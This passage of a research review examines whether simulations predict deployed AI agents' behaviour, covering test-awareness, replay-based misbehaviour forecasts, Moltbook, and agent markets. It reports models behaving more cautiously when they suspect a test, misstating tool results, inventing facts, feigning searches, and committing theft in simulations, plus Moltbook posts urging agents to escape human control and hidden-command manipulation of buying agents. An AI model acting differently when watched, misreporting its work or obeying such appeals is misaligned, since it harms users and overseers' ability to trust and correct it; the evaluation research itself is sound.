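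Models can easily recognise textbook games as experiments, although in Bin Tareaf's benchmark, whether a model recognised a game did not predict how it played. Simulated price-setting is harder to recognise in one respect, because a deployed pricing agent might also see little more than a table of numbers. But a model that suspects a test for collusion might lower its prices. Simulations in which teams of agents work on real code are probably the hardest to tell apart from deployment, unless the task contains an obvious moral dilemma.

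Comparing two conditions removes this bias only if awareness affects both equally. In the sepsis experiment described earlier, the single agent handled the whole job, while each coder in a team was responsible for one module. The single agent may have been more likely to recognise that its safety was being tested and to act cautiously as a result. Some of its advantage over the team could then come from this awareness rather than from clearer responsibility.

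Researchers can test whether agents' beliefs about their setting affect their behavior by running the same society several times and varying only what the agents are told. They could tell the agents nothing about the setting in one run, that it is a simulation in another, that someone will review their conduct in a third, and that they are playing characters in a fourth. If the amount of theft or deception stays the same, these beliefs are unlikely to be driving it. The statements should appear close to the important decisions, since Mythos 5 often disregarded a reminder from a few turns earlier. It would also help to begin with ordinary work, as Alt did after finding that models often suspected a test when the hazard appeared immediately.

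## How well have simulations matched agents in real use?

Researchers can test whether agents' beliefs about their setting change a result, but to learn how close the result is to real use, they have to compare it with records of deployed agents. Few have done so, partly because companies keep most of these records private. The most careful comparison concerns single chatbots. For groups of agents, the best evidence comes from a social network and an office market, but nobody set up either one to test a simulation.

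### What a proper test looks like

A simulation has predictive validity if it correctly forecasts measurements that its makers did not use to build it. To test this, researchers need an outcome they can measure the same way in the simulation and in deployment, such as how often agents book something their users did not want. They run the simulation, record the forecast, and only then look at the deployment data. They also compare the forecast with a simple rule, such as "the rate will stay the same", because a simulation that is no more accurate than the rule adds little.

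Anthropic's replays of its security incidents helped explain what had happened but did not test a forecast, because the outcome was already known.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has come close to this design. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used conversations with one model to forecast how often the next model would misbehave. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecast for each kind was the share of replies that showed it. After the release, the researchers measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations.

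The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before its release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. For three earlier models, the team made its comparisons in retrospect.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
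| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Four of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.*

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes well. The real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 13 cases, nine of which were analyzed retrospectively. The simulation was right about the direction in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, was right in 7 (54%). Three of its six misses concerned extremist content, for which it had found no failures in any model and so could not predict a change.

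Across 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here, because some faults are far more common than others in every model, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate strongly. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change.

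In the registered test, the simulation did not beat that rule overall. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Such a simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a company most needs a forecast.

### Why the largest forecasts failed

The worst forecast was for the calculator fault, which turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This splits the error into two parts:

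real rate / forecast = (real rate / same-model rate) × (same-model rate / forecast),

where the same-model rate is the rate in that replay. The first part compares the same model on the same kind of conversation, so it measures how far the simulated environment differs from the real one. The second part compares two replays in the same environment, so it measures the effect of using conversations from an older model.

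The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was a difference, which it has since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the production software. Because the model and the users' messages were both real, this supports Li and Tao's argument that the environment can dominate an outcome.

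Tools are harder to reproduce. The files and websites that an agent used last month may have changed, and a company can't safely test an unreleased model on live systems. So a separate experiment, with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, another model that compared simulated and real sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the level of guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and a read-only connection to network services. Looking real is only face validity, but replaying the same model also gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones.

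GPT-5.2 also rarely classified the replayed conversations as tests. It labelled about 5% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations. Its rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real ones.

### What a version for groups would need

OpenAI's method forecasts one reply to one person. Its researchers saw no meaningful improvement in early trials that simulated several turns, but later turns are likely to matter more in groups of agents. If a new pricing agent cuts its price, its rivals respond, and after a few rounds the old records no longer describe the market. Researchers would have to let the simulation continue from the recorded starting point, with working versions of all the other agents.

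This requires records from every party to the interaction, who may work for competing companies. It also requires the shared environment, such as stock levels and search rankings, and rules that still work when the simulation grows. Lee and colleagues warn that a turn-taking system that works for a few agents may fail when many agents flood the channel to get in first. The forecast should be of an outcome for the whole group, such as the average price.

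The same-model replay is the part most worth copying. For example, a marketplace operator that wants to know what will happen when half of its sellers switch to a new model could first simulate last month's market with the agents that were actually there. If the simulated prices differ from the real ones by more than chance would explain, the simulation misrepresents the environment or the other agents, and its forecast for the new model will probably be wrong too.

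Outside researchers rarely have such records, but public data can partly replace them. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Researchers who study groups of agents could use a similar public collection of agents' negotiations and transactions.

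### Moltbook and the people behind its agents

The largest public record of agents interacting comes from Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026. It resembles Reddit, but its accounts are meant to belong to AI agents. People typically run these agents with OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and install a file with instructions to visit Moltbook regularly and work through a checklist. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.3 million posts and 17.7 million comments from 183,565 accounts by the end of July.

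In Moltbook's first days, agents appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism and publish manifestos against humanity. This resembled *Project Sid*, whose simulated agents had spread a religion. But if people told the Moltbook agents what to write, the resemblance is little evidence that the simulation matched how agents behave in real use.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use timing to separate autonomous posting from human-influenced posting. An agent running without human prompts wakes on a schedule, so the gaps between its posts should be fairly even, whereas a person might prompt it at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's gaps by their average. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5, which Li interprets as autonomous, and 54.8% had a ratio above 1, which Li interprets as human-influenced. None of six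 widely reported phenomena, including the religion and the manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous account.

However, uneven timing is weak evidence that a person was involved. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found uneven timing in 99 of 100 highly active accounts. They still concluded that scripts ran these accounts, because a quarter of the gaps between actions were shorter than a second. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. But Li's paper contradicts itself about what followed, reporting both that human-influenced accounts returned first and that autonomous ones resumed before people did.

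The share of activity that people directed is therefore unknown, but other evidence suggests it was substantial. Li cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed to have, and journalists who found that a security hole let people post as any agent. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe.

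Human involvement can also distort findings about the agents. Zhang and colleagues report that posts they classified as attacks scored six times as high as other posts. The four highest-scoring attacks all urged agents to break free of human control or used similar rhetoric, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that such appeals work better on agents than technical attacks. But in their data, those four posts account for more than half of all the points that attack posts received. Three came from accounts that Li links to a bot farm, which posted nearly all its comments on a single day. Zhang and colleagues also describe a post with working code that exploited a fault in the voting system. The scores may therefore reflect manipulation by a few people more than what agents find persuasive.

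### Do agents on Moltbook build relationships?

In Smallville, agents remembered one another and came to a party at the agreed time. On Moltbook, agents seldom reply to an agent that has replied to them. Researchers measure this with reciprocity, the share of links that go both ways, where a link means one account has replied to another. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers Moltbook's first few days, and *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers its first month.

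| Study | Period covered | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 3.5 days | 19.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 days | 4.1% |
| Li | 14 days | 1.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | About a month | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | 3.3% |

The human networks these studies use for comparison mostly have rates between 20% and 70%. Nobody has established why Holtz's figure is so much higher than the other studies' figures. The studies collected their data differently, and Li counted only comments on another account's posts, while Holtz also counted replies to comments. The platform's growth may also have contributed. Li found that 86% of first contacts came through new posts in the feed, and an agent that replies to whatever appears there is less likely to meet the same partner again on a larger platform.

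Di Ciocco and colleagues compared Moltbook with six months of Reddit in 2008, soon after Reddit let users create their own communities. They found much less back-and-forth on Moltbook, so Moltbook being new doesn't explain the low rates.

Agents on Moltbook also had little lasting influence on one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents' posts barely changed in response to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and that no lasting leaders or shared opinions about influential accounts emerged. Groups in the naming game quickly agreed on a name, but that game gives agents points for agreeing, which Moltbook does not.

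The scaffolds also differ, so these differences don't show that Smallville was wrong about language models. Smallville's scaffold gave each agent relevant memories at every step. Moltbook's checklist strongly affects what its agents do. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until an update made upvoting a step in the checklist. Agents might therefore hold longer conversations if the checklist included a step to return to their own threads.

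Memory could matter as well. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that Moltbook agents have no lasting memory, while Li and colleagues list lasting memory among the platform's distinctive features. Both could be right about some agents, since owners configure their own. Di Ciocco and colleagues acknowledge that researchers generally do not know an account's model, prompt, memory or tools.

### Norms and hostility on Moltbook

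Feng and colleagues report better evidence of norms. They examined 189 communities with at least 100 posts each and grouped similar posts. In 69% of the communities, a language model judged that at least one group of posts followed a clear norm. Agents also objected when others broke the pattern. After automated posts for a token-trading scheme spread across the site, the researchers found 886 posts discussing them in communities unrelated to trading, of which 34% were complaints.

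However, posts for that scheme made up 57% of the dataset, and all had the same machine-readable format. This repetition may come from one script that many owners installed. Under Anagnou and Salge's definition, a norm must depend on reward or punishment. The complaints resemble enforcement, but the study doesn't show that they changed anyone's behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 93% of communities covered every topic in roughly equal proportions. Communities can share a style of post without sharing a subject, but a shared style is a weaker result than the specialised roles and collective rules that Altera reported in *Project Sid*.

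Two studies of hostility seem to disagree. Feng and colleagues conclude that conflict is contagious, because 13.7% of comments on hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% of those on other posts. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, conclude that agents mostly neutralise negativity. In their data, 53% of replies to negative messages were neutral and 30% were negative.

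The results are compatible. When Ben chaabane and colleagues shuffled the replies at random, only 20% of replies to negative messages were negative, so a negative message does make a negative reply more likely. But for negativity to keep spreading, each negative message would have to produce at least one more on average. A negative post received 1.54 comments on average, so if 30% of these were negative, it produced only about

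1.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.46

negative comments. Most comments received no reply at all, so a typical exchange died out quickly. Some of the negative replies may also simply reflect a gloomy topic.

This contrasts with Emergence World, where crime kept rising in one simulated town and Claude agents turned to theft in another. But Moltbook's agents could only post, comment and vote. They had no energy supply to defend and no tool for arson, so their mild replies are weak evidence of how they would behave if they had to compete for resources.

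More basically, Moltbook is an imperfect test because no team published a forecast from a simulation before the site opened, which left researchers free to choose afterwards which similarities to emphasise. People also caused several of the largest disturbances, including the flood of comments and the security breach, and a simulation that contains only agents can't predict such events. The site's operator could make the record much more useful by marking which model wrote each post and whether the post followed a direct instruction from an owner.

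### Two markets run by agents

Markets allow a closer comparison because researchers have studied similar tasks with invented and real goods. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which customers' agents look for restaurants or home-improvement services, negotiate with businesses' agents and pay. Its main experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the employees' market mentioned earlier. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had a budget of $100.

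Anthropic ran four copies of this market and carried out the trades from only one, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison between stronger and weaker models comes mainly from two other copies, in which each agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Nobody exchanged goods in those two copies, so the comparison is partly a simulation. This is probably not a serious weakness, because people could not intervene in any of the copies and learned only afterwards which copy's trades would be carried out.

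**Model strength.** The choice of model mattered in both markets. For the same item, an Opus seller in Project Deal obtained $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. In Microsoft's simulation, leading models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search system showed them suitable businesses. The two findings agree only loosely, because Anthropic measured which side got the better price and Microsoft measured how much value customers got from their purchases.

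The employees rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. A company that compared a simulation only with users' ratings or complaints could therefore miss a real disadvantage.

**Instructions.** Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect in Project Deal. Sellers who asked for this received about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. In the pricing simulations, a few sentences changed prices substantially. The results may differ because the simulated agents chose their own prices, while the employees in Project Deal had already told their agents what they wanted for each item. With only 69 people, Project Deal could also have missed a moderate effect. Microsoft's tests mostly concerned a kind of instruction that Anthropic did not test, in which businesses tried to manipulate customers'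 agents with false claims or hidden commands.

**First offers.** Microsoft's agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so responding faster gave 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. We can't confirm or refute this from Project Deal, because most of its goods were second-hand and a buyer probably rarely had several offers for the same thing. Anthropic's evidence about first offers is about their size, not their timing. For example, an Opus agent asked $60 for a laboratory-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35.

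The two settings also differ in what the agents know. The simulated customers had a complete description of what they wanted, but real people leave things out. For example, one agent in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The participants in Project Deal were also colleagues trading with the company's money, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive.

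A proper test would put Project Deal's items, interviews and models into a simulated market and record the predicted prices and number of deals before running the real market. It should also include competing businesses, because agents would face them in the markets that matter most for policy. There is little field evidence of this kind apart from the data on petrol prices, which concern older software.

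### What a clean record cannot rule out

Even a simulation that matched its target perfectly could miss rare failures. Suppose a team runs a simulation 300 times, independently, and sees no failure. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰,

which is about 5% when p is 1%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In a million similar interactions, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures. As a rule of thumb, n runs without a failure leave an upper limit of about 3/n, so the team would need about three million clean runs to bring the limit down to one in a million.

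Large companies face the same problem. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing it.

They suggest testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use, then adjusting the results for how common those situations are. Suppose a failure on a booking platform can happen only with urgent requests, which make up 1% of interactions. After 300 clean runs with urgent requests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% for those requests and 0.01% for all interactions, or 100 failures per million. But the team must know which situations are dangerous and how common they are, and old records may contain no examples of dangers that a new tool creates.

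The runs must also be independent, so a simulated town of 300 agents counts as one run, not 300. Failures in deployment may be linked too, since thousands of agents on the same model could all respond badly to one change in a website. An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures happen together. A company's staff could probably correct 10,000 failed bookings by hand if they were spread over a year, at about 27 a day, but not if they all happened within an hour.
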